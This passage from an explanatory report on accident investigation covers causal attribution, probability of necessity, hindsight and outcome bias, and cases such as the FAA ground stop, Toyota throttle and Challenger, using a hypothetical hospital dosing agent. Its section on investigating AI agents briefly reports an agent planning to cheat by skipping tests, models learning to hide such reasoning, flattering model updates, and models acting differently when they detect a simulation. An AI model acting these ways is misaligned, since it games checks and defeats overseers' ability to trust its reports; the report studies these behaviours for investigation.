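| Inadequate control | The information that each controller lacked | The check had no independent weight | Connect a scale to the check |

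All three findings are true, but only the third leads to a remedy for the shared field.

The investigator must also decide when to stop asking why. A clerk typed pounds because the form did not show a unit, the hospital bought that form because it was cheap, and the chain of causes can be extended indefinitely. Rasmussen observed in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990) that people tend to stop at a familiar cause with a known cure. The stopping point therefore depends partly on who is investigating and what they can change.

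The US air traffic disruption of November 2026 is an example. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* dates the technical problem to about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the agency halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. People with different responsibilities then gave different explanations.

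L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre-optic cable. It has asked the manufacturer to modify the software, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Bedford blamed a bad installation. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, he said that an L3Harris technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had failed to install the router on 21 October. He said the technician returned on 13 November, did not realise that the fibre line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through", which flooded the network with messages.

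Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris too. His department asked its inspector general to investigate the company and said the FAA should have better oversight, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). President Trump said the main problem was an "ancient" system. His administration was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace it.

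These explanations could all be true. A forced installation could have triggered an incompatibility that careful work would not have, and a newer network might have survived both. Engineers could test the first two separately in a laboratory by connecting the two types of router over a sound fibre line, then repeating the forced installation with compatible routers. If the flood appears only when both conditions are present, removing either would have prevented it, and there is little point in arguing over which was the root cause.

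None of the explanations covers the network's design in much depth. According to the Los Angeles Times article *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), controllers reported trouble on both their primary and backup lines. An analyst using the control model would ask why messages from one radio site in Arkansas could reach both lines. If that path stays open, another faulty device could send messages through it.

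### Clearing a suspected cause

Many people wondered whether AI had caused the ground stop. WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* noted that the FAA had begun using SMART, an AI-assisted system for planning air traffic, nationwide on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. Carr's *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the evening of the ground stop that there was no initial sign of a link, but that officials were looking into it. The timing was a good reason to check but weak evidence of a connection, because a large network undergoes many changes in any three days.

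The next day Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". But according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), investigators had not yet identified the defective equipment or the root cause. A lack of evidence means more after a thorough search, and investigators had been searching for only a day.

The evidence against an AI cause grew stronger as investigators worked out the physical sequence of events. The older equipment had been receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators identified two possible sources, the site in El Dorado and a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas, and blocking them helped stabilise the network. By December both Bedford and L3Harris could describe how a new router had produced those attempts, and neither description involved SMART.

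Even a complete explanation that leaves out a suspected cause doesn't strictly rule it out, because causes can combine. Microsoft named four contributing factors in its own outage and said that the reduced capacity alone would not have been enough to cause it. To rule out SMART fully, an investigator would have to show that the network would have failed without it. One way would be to compare the traffic SMART was sending over the affected network with the flood from the two sites. A direct link is less likely because specialists in one office use SMART to prepare recommendations, which reach controllers through a command centre.

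Microsoft ruled out AI even faster. In an early post it blamed "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" and traced this to an earlier upgrade of network capacity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). It later replaced that explanation with the July defect, so it had ruled out AI before it correctly identified the cause. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft still ruled out AI tools. That could mean only that no AI agent was changing the servers on the day, or it could also mean that no AI tool had helped write the faulty change in July. Verifying the second claim would require the history of the change, including who or what wrote and reviewed it.

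Both organisations were judging themselves, and both had an interest in the answer, since Microsoft sells AI products and the FAA had just introduced an $875 million one. But both admitted embarrassing failures, either their own or those of a contractor they supervised. The available evidence favours their conclusion, and the inspector general may be able to test it independently in the FAA's case.

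Tracing this disruption to a faulty router in Arkansas rather than to SMART also provides little evidence about SMART's safety, and none about the quality of its recommendations. In October, House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office to audit SMART, partly because they feared that it might invent safety-critical information. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports both the request and the officials' denials.

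### Did the flaw cause this harm?

Back in the hospital, a lawyer might argue that the shared field causes most harmful doses and therefore probably caused this one. The first part is a claim about a rate, and the second is about one patient. Statisticians connect them with the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have happened without a factor, given that both the factor and the harm were present. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it formally in *Probabilities of Causation* (1999). Under certain assumptions,

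probability of necessity = 1 − P(harm without the factor) / P(harm with the factor)

Suppose 20 of every 100,000 patients suffer some injury when a factor is present and 10 when it is absent. About 10 of the 20 injured patients would have been injured anyway, so there is a 50% chance that any one of them would have escaped injury without the factor. This chance is called the probability of necessity. Some courts have used a doubling of risk as a threshold. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995, a US appeals court heard claims that the drug Bendectin had caused birth defects and required statistical evidence that it had more than doubled the risk.

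The shared-field design causes 12 harmful doses a year, and the repaired design would cause 2.1. Before anyone reads a log, the probability that any given one of the 12 would not have happened without the shared field is therefore 1 − 2.1/12, or about 83%.

Investigators can then use the log to resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. If the field held the wrong weight, the probability that a check with its own scale would have stopped the dose rises from 83% to 99%. If the weight was right, the probability falls to zero, because the overdose came from an agent error that the check missed, and the scale would have given the check the same weight. The 83% is a weighted average of these two cases, since ten of the 12 harmful doses involve a wrong weight. A court that relied on the average would blame the shared field for every overdose and be wrong in about one case in six.

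The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning that people with and without the factor are otherwise at equal risk. Suppose the investigator now wants to know whether the overdose caused the collapse. If 4% of patients who receive such an overdose collapse, compared with 1% of patients on the correct dose, the formula gives a probability of 75%. But recorded weights go out of date mainly when patients have lost weight through illness, and very ill patients collapse more often anyway. If 2% of equally ill patients collapse on the correct dose, the probability is only 50%.

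The second assumption is that the factor never prevents the harm. Suppose that in the example of 20 injuries with the factor and 10 without it, the factor also protects 5 patients who would otherwise have been injured. Then only 5 of the 20 would have been injured anyway, and the factor caused the other 15, so the right answer is 75%. When there is no confounding but the factor sometimes prevents harm, the formula gives a minimum for the share of injuries the factor caused.

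Timing can also make the formula misleading. Greenland and Robins warned in *Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions* (1988) that counts of extra cases can miss harm that a factor merely brings forward. If an overdose makes a patient collapse on Monday who would otherwise have collapsed on Thursday, a count over the whole week would find no extra collapses, even though the overdose caused the one on Monday. Before using the formula, the investigator has to specify the harm and the time by which it must have occurred.

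### The Toyota throttle dispute

The hospital can settle its case because the log preserved the weight. The dispute over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars is much harder to settle because the decisive record may never have existed.

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers believed that the electronic throttle was also at fault, and the US road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. NASA's 2011 report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, identified two hypothetical ways in which the electronics could open the throttle without recording a fault code: a particular pair of faults in the pedal sensors, and a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system failed to detect. NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines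 of code for a path that could lead to such a malfunction and found none.

The regulator concluded that there was no electronic cause for dangerous high-speed acceleration. NASA was more careful, stating that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such complex electronics and software free of errors, so failing to prove that the throttle system was the cause did not rule it out.

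Two years later an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped off a highway and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had studied the source code for much longer than NASA's team could. He described a program task that calculated the throttle opening and also ran several of the safeguards. If corrupted memory stopped that task, the throttle could stay open with those safeguards disabled, a common-cause failure. When testers deliberately stopped the task in a Camry, the engine kept driving the car, and a driver who was already braking might have had to release the brake completely before a remaining safeguard would act.

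Barr also testified that NASA had relied on Toyota's statement that the processor's memory was protected against corruption, when the 2005 Camry's memory was not. If he was right, NASA's failure to find a software cause is weaker evidence than it appeared in 2011. However, Barr was a paid expert for one side, and other engineers cannot check most of his full report because it is confidential.

Even if Barr was right on every technical point, he had shown only that a flaw existed and could cause this kind of crash. Nobody found a trace of a stopped task in Bookout's car, and Barr said the computer would have lost any such trace when it restarted. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal, while her lawyers said long skid marks showed she had been trying to stop. The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it could decide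 on punitive damages.

A civil jury has to decide only what is more likely than not, and it may combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that pedal mistakes cause nine such crashes for every one caused by the software. Before considering the evidence from a particular crash, the chance that software caused it is 10%. If the skid marks and the driver's testimony are 20 times as likely after a software failure as after a pedal mistake, the odds that software caused the crash become 20 to 9, or about 69%. A jury could reasonably find for the plaintiff at that figure. But nobody had measured either ratio, and if the evidence were only 10 times as likely after a software failure, the chance would fall to 53%.

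The verdict is therefore compatible with NASA's study. NASA did not find a software cause in a class of cars, while the jury accepted one as the better explanation of a particular crash. A record of the task's state that survived a restart could have decided the case either way.

### What a single accident cannot reveal

An investigator usually can't establish what would have followed if one step had gone differently. The hospital's records can show that a check with its own scale would have refused the dose, but not what the nurse would have done next. She might have weighed the patient again, or overridden the check because the drug was urgent.

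An accident also doesn't show how many opportunities there were for the same harm. To turn one harmful dose into a rate, the hospital needs the number of orders that could have led to one. L3Harris appealed to this kind of count when it said that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. That record is reassuring about the new routers only if those sites combined the same two types of equipment. FedScoop reported that the company had told lawmakers that 400 upgraded routers were in place but only 69 were operating. If only those 69 could have started a flood, L3Harris has much less trouble-free experience with the new routers than the thousands of sites suggest.

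Finally, the records of an accident contain little about flaws that played no part in it. For example, the dosing agent can keep proposing doses without limit after the check rejects one. This flaw left nothing in the log because the check approved the overdose at the first attempt, so even a perfect investigation of the collapse would not find it.

An accident sometimes exposes a second flaw by putting unusual stress on a system. When Microsoft's gateway servers failed, a separate issue caused the safeguards that normally separate the parts of the gateway to fail too, and the outage became global. A smaller failure might not have tested those safeguards. IBTimes UK quotes a Microsoft executive, Charles Lamanna, as saying the component had gone through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. Investigations of those failures could have revealed the weakness only if somebody had examined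 more than the damage each one did.

### Investigating an AI agent

Ezell and colleagues turn their system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors into a list of hypotheses to test after incidents that involve AI agents. System factors include the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools). System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which lead most directly to the harm.

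In the hospital, an investigator might use the framework like this:

| Factor | Hypothesis about the overdose | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training and feedback | Training rewarded quick answers over questions to staff | Training documentation, and access to the model for experiments |
| System: scaffolding | The code removed the unit before passing the weight to the model | Source code, and the exact text the model received |
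| Contextual: tools | The agent had no means of asking for a new weighing | The agent's permissions and the tools' documentation that day |
| Contextual: information | The record held pounds | The stored value, its history and a fresh weighing |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent saw the unit but ignored it | The agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions |

The second and last rows show why the exact input matters. If the hospital keeps only the final order, nobody can tell whether the model ignored the unit or never received it. Retraining the model would address only the first problem.

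System factors can be difficult to establish, even for a developer with every record. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. Logs of flattering answers would not have shown which changes were responsible. To find out, an investigator would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes, which few people outside the company could afford to do.

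If an agent's written reasoning contains a plan to misbehave, that is good evidence that it had the plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an agent's reasoning plainly showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence that there was no plan. They also cite evidence that if developers penalise a model for such thoughts during training, it can learn to misbehave without writing them down.

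The records may also be incomplete for practical reasons. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers may be unable to monitor everything users give a model, that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that the memory systems of existing agents may not let investigators trace an incident. Tracing is harder when several agents work together, because one agent's mistake may cause harm through another.

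#### Replaying the incident

An investigator who has the inputs can rerun the agent with a simulated pump, starting just before it set the dose. The check is an ordinary program, so it will approve the same dose every time it is given the same record. Rerunning the check with a weight from a separate source shows whether it approved the dose because of the shared field.

The investigator needs to replay the agent's run many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent sets an overdose in 70 of 100 replays with the original record, and in 7 of 100 when the record shows the unit. The probability that the missing unit was necessary is then 1 − 7/70, or 90%, on the same assumptions as before. Confounding is much less of a concern here, because the investigator changes only one thing. AISI did something similar when it edited Mythos 5's summary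 of its own actions to see whether the edit would stop the model's attacks.

Replaying an incident shows how the agent tends to act in that situation. It can't show what happened in the run in which the patient was harmed, and an agent that sets an overdose in only 1 of 100 replays may still have done so during the incident. An investigator who clears the agent after ten replays without an error makes the same mistake as a tester who trusts a short trial without errors.

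Even with the random choice of words turned off, a model may not give the same answer twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, set it to always choose the most probable next word, and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changed the rounding in its calculations. This could change which word was chosen, and one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. When they rewrote the calculations so that group size had no effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. A developer can therefore get exact replays, but only if the system was built this way before the incident.

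The vendor may also have changed the model since the accident. If a newer version handles the same order safely, either the update fixed the problem or the problem was never in the model, and the investigator can't tell which without the old version. Changes to the system prompt, the scaffolding or a tool create the same difficulty, so the hospital's contract should require the vendor to keep every version of the system used in patient care.

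Missing records can make a replay misleading. Suppose a nurse corrects a patient's weight from 176 to 80 after the collapse, and the database keeps only the latest value. The replayed agent then reads 80, sets a safe dose, and appears not to be at fault. Even a complete replay may differ from the original in ways the model can detect, such as a patient whose other readings never change. If the model detects that it is in a simulation, it may behave differently, as it might in a test before release.

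## How does knowing the outcome change judgements of what was foreseeable?

Suppose the hospital's investigator finds an email in which an engineer pointed out, four months before the patient collapsed, that the agent and the check read the weight from the same field. Nobody replied. The email looks like a prediction to someone reading it after the collapse. The manager who received it says it was one of dozens of similar messages that month. She may be making excuses, but people who know the outcome are also poor judges of how things looked beforehand.

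### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some received only the account. Fischhoff told the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, varying which one, so most of them believed something false.

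Students who had only the account gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made this comparison for 24 reported outcomes across all the events, and the students who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely in every case. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

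The outcome that students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator who knows about the overdose may likewise pick out the engineer's email as important.

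Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average increase was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it.

Later research suggests that the average effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar difference of 0.39 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, a person who knows the outcome has about a 61% chance of giving a higher estimate than a person who does not, compared with 50% if there were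 no bias.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis of all its comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. The bias is therefore a good reason to take precautions in a review, but not proof that any particular reviewer is wrong.

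Knowing the outcome can also distort how people judge a decision when they know exactly how risky it was, an effect called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still showed the bias.

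The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, in which nobody could know more than the stated odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In the medical experiment each student saw both endings, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one ending, as an accident investigator does. The effect of the ending on their evaluations of the decision was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, at least twice the average size of hindsight bias.

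Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgements. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases with bad outcomes and wrote a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to review the care. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points.

### From a higher estimate to a finding of negligence

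Courts face this problem whenever they decide whether someone should have foreseen an injury. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), some people decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and decided whether it had been negligent. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was worth taking, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent.

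A modest shift in opinion can change many verdicts, because a verdict is yes or no and some people are always close to switching from one to the other. If the flood had shifted opinions by the average of 0.39 standard deviations, the 24% would have become about 38%. The actual rise was larger, perhaps because people were also reacting to the damage.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to separate these reactions. Participants read about a farmer who houses fruit pickers beside a river and spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens. When a flood then killed three people, participants thought that the flood had been more likely, that the farmer had been more negligent, and that she deserved more blame and punishment. Their higher estimates of probability and negligence could explain nearly all of the extra blame, but only about a third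 of the extra punishment.

Most of this evidence comes from students and members of the public. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the evidence about professional judges is sparse and mixed.

A reviewer can sometimes be right to take the outcome into account. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Once the hospital's investigator has the manager's emails and the results of any tests she ordered, the outcome adds little to an assessment of her decision.

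### The warnings that preceded nothing

The manager's defence is that the email did not stand out from the others. Investigators of the overdose will find the warning that preceded it, but nobody has a reason to collect similar warnings that no accident followed. Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that his work was inspired partly by Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals buried in noise.

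Suppose that 1 design in 1,000 is dangerous, and that engineers raise a warning about 80% of dangerous designs and 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 designs, the numbers would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 designs with a warning are dangerous, or about 1.6%. But if every dangerous design eventually causes an accident, investigators will find an earlier warning in 80% of their cases and might conclude that organisations keep ignoring obvious signs. They would find the same 80% if engineers had also raised warnings about 80% of the safe designs, in which case a warning would not help distinguish dangerous designs from safe ones. Investigators can't tell from accident files alone how often safe designs also drew warnings.

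A 1.6% chance that a design is dangerous can justify testing it. Suppose a dangerous design will eventually cause a loss of $10 million, and a $2,000 test always reveals whether a design is dangerous. Leaving a design with a warning untested would then cost about $160,000 on average (1.6% of $10 million), far more than the test. Testing all 5,075 designs with warnings would cost about $10 million and prevent $800 million in losses. The warning alone would not justify a $250,000 redesign, but a failed test would.

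About 98 of every 100 tests will find nothing, so an engineer who follows up 20 warnings a year will wait about three years on average for the first real one, and may by then have decided that the work is pointless. Managers can reduce this risk by telling engineers at the start how rarely a test should find something. At the hospital, trying a wrong weight in a test record would have taken only a few minutes.

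### Near misses read as successes

Before anyone is hurt, people who judge risk by outcomes tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants directing a simulated Mars rover were more willing to drive through bad weather if they knew that earlier drives through it had ended safely.

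Avoiding harm is some evidence that a system is safe, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose the dosing system's check occasionally approves overdoses, and nurses notice nine out of ten of them before the pump starts. There is a 73% chance that they will notice all of the first three. Staff may then feel reassured by the three catches, although one in ten of these overdoses will still reach a patient.

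How a near miss is described can affect how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer risks and more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened than when they saw it as one that did not occur. A hospital could therefore report that an overdose passed the check and only a nurse's attention prevented an injury, rather than that staff resolved the problem.

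In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can get used to near misses. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and again after several later flights. Each time they analysed the damage, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. Every safe return made the next decision to fly easier to defend. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 a joint failed after a freezing night, and *Challenger* broke apart with seven people on board.

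The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might not work in the cold. But damage had occurred on both warm and cold flights, so the link with temperature looked weak. After the accident, a presidential commission also considered the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

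So leaving out the uneventful cases can hide a danger as well as make a warning look stronger than it was. The commission knew the outcome when it chose to examine temperature, but the engineers had already identified the cold as the problem before the launch.

### Do the remedies work?

Telling people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski found that an instruction designed to counteract the bias did not significantly change verdicts. Guilbault and colleagues found as much bias in studies that tried to reduce it as in studies that did not. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, cites a similar conclusion from research on lawsuits against auditors.

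Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, recommends that investigators work out why each action made sense to the people involved at the time. In his method, investigators first describe the events in the language of the people who did the work, and divide a long sequence into episodes. For each episode, they establish what information was available, then what people were trying to do and what they were likely to notice. They use psychological terms such as "loss of situation awareness" only after these steps, and link each term to specific evidence.

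Dekker uses the investigation of a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, to show how investigations can go wrong. Investigators concluded that the crew had been in a hurry from remarks the pilots made over more than half an hour. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context, and that investigators chose them because they already had haste in mind as an explanation. The aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that they were turning the wrong way. But a crew busy with other tasks may not notice a reading that is available to them.

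The method is plausible, but Dekker reports no test of whether it reduces bias. Fischhoff's students could not recover their earlier ignorance just by trying. An investigator with a dated record of what people saw and said should do better, though this too needs testing. An investigator who assumes that every action made sense at the time may also err the other way and find a sympathetic explanation for carelessness.

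**Imagining failure.** Hindsight might also be useful before an accident. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends using this effect in a "premortem". Before a project starts, its team assumes that it has failed disastrously, and each member writes down reasons why.

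Klein has written that this kind of imagining improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The 1989 experiments don't support a claim that strong, because the researchers examined the reasons people gave without checking whether those reasons turned out to be correct. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared a premortem with other ways of criticising a plan and found that it reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence could help if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that the team has found the real flaw. A hospital could test premortems more directly by comparing the lists of problems they produce with later incident reports, as researchers have done for FMEA.

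**Recording predictions.** A written prediction at least prevents people from misremembering what they expected. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When asked to recall their estimates up to six months later, people overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

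However, a record does not stop its readers from being biased. Kneer and Skoczeń asked 175 people to estimate the probability of the flood before revealing whether it had happened, but this did not significantly reduce the effect of the outcome on their later judgements. Having an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand worked best. Showing people the flood and no-flood cases side by side also helped, and about four in five then gave both nearly the same probability.

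The hospital could combine these findings by recording its estimate of each risk, with reasons, before the dosing system goes into use. After an accident, it could give that estimate to reviewers who had no part in the decision. It could also ask some of them to judge the decision without telling them what happened next. A poor estimate would still mislead them, so they would also need to see the reasons for it.

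### When hindsight bias becomes an excuse

Anyone who ignored a clear warning can claim that the danger is obvious only in hindsight. If investigators always accepted that defence, nobody would be found negligent. A useful test of the defence has to depend on facts that a reviewer can establish without asking how obvious the danger seems now.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that omitting a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Hindsight bias inflates the probability in this formula, but that does not always change the result. In the earlier example, the expected loss from a design with a warning was $158,000, so omitting a $2,000 test was negligent even without hindsight bias, but omitting a $250,000 redesign was not. If hindsight doubles a juror's estimate of the odds of danger, as it roughly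 did for Fischhoff's students, the expected loss rises to about $310,000 and omitting the redesign seems negligent too.

A warning that names the path to harm is much stronger evidence of danger than a general warning that an AI system may make mistakes, which applies equally to safe systems. Suppose engineers describe a specific path to harm in 40% of dangerous designs, but only 0.1% of safe ones. A design with such a warning then has about a 29% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1.6%.

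The reviewer also needs to know whether the warning reached someone who could act on it, how much time or money it would have taken to check, and how that person handled other warnings. If the warning went to a shared mailbox that nobody read, the fault may lie with whoever designed the reporting process. A manager who was working through dozens of warnings in a sensible order has a better defence than one who had stopped reading them.

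By these standards, criticism of the decision to launch *Challenger* is hard to dismiss as hindsight. Engineers warned about the seals and the cold to managers who could stop the launch and could have waited for warmer weather. Vaughan's account explains why experienced people who followed their organisation's rules still decided to fly. That is a strong reason to change the rules, but the warning was still clear.

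The hospital manager's case is also weak if she read the email, because it named the shared field and she could have arranged a test within minutes. Her best defence would be a record of what she did with the other messages and why. If the hospital requires managers to write a reason whenever they close a warning without testing it, a later reviewer can compare the warning that came true with the dozens that did not.

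## Which kinds of flaw can be found in time, and which cannot?

The hospital manager could have confirmed the engineer's warning with a single test record. Other flaws cannot be confirmed this way, because no one suspects them or no available test would expose them. Scholars disagree about how common such flaws are. The British sociologist Barry Turner thought disasters build up over years while people ignore the warning signs. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that some systems are bound to produce accidents that nobody can foresee in detail. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, says suitable analysis can find the flaws behind most such accidents. John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues that some accidents result from engineering beliefs that were reasonable but wrong.

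### Four explanations of why accidents come as a surprise

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined public inquiries into three major disasters. Turner found that institutions had held rigid beliefs, been distracted by "decoy" problems and neglected complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan in Wales, for example, residents had complained about a heap of coal waste before it slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. According to *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on classic work in the field, Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters* introduced the term "disaster incubation" for this slow build-up. If he is right, people can find most serious flaws in time, and the hard part is getting an organisation to respond.

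The main objection is that an investigator who searches backwards from a disaster will nearly always find something that looks like a warning. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) goes further and argues that the warning may have been indistinguishable from the ordinary messiness of a working technology. This objection is weaker when somebody had described, before the accident, how the harm could occur.

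Perrow built his theory on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he called the industry's improvements to training, equipment and design useful but minor steps. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he identified two properties that make a system dangerous. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that operators don't expect or can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so fast and automatically that nobody has time to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in one department rarely spreads to another, and an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

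In such a system, trivial faults can combine into a disaster. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and any three of them have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of failing together in a way that causes an accident. There are about 166 million groups of three, so the plant would have an accident about once every six years. Each combination would recur only once in a billion years, so studying one accident does little to prevent the next. Perrow called these accidents "normal" to mean that they were inevitable, not that they were common.

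An analyst can study dangerous states directly, without foreseeing every combination of events that leads to them. Millions of combinations may lead to the same few states, such as a reactor that is losing water while its operators think it is full.

Leveson and the computer scientist Clark Turner argue in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that most accidents come from complex interactions between a system's components and activities. They also note that most computer-related accidents involve errors in the software's requirements, such as a condition nobody thought to include, rather than mistakes in the code. An analyst can look for missing requirements before the system goes into use.

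Leveson's position depends on the word "suitable", which is a problem because after any accident a critic can describe an analysis that would have found the cause. Only analyses completed beforehand can test the claim. The blind trial of STPA on a turbine-driven pump is encouraging, but it covered one simple system. Analysts also have to rely on what engineers currently know about materials, software and people.

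Downer defines an "epistemic accident" as one that occurs because a technological assumption turns out to be false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. Engineers can't reproduce the whole world in a test, so they use theory to decide which conditions matter. If the theory is wrong, the test may leave out the condition that causes the accident. Downer developed the argument in *737-Cabriolet* (2011) and in *Rational Accidents* (2024), where he argues that even the most rigorous assessments can contain undetectable errors.

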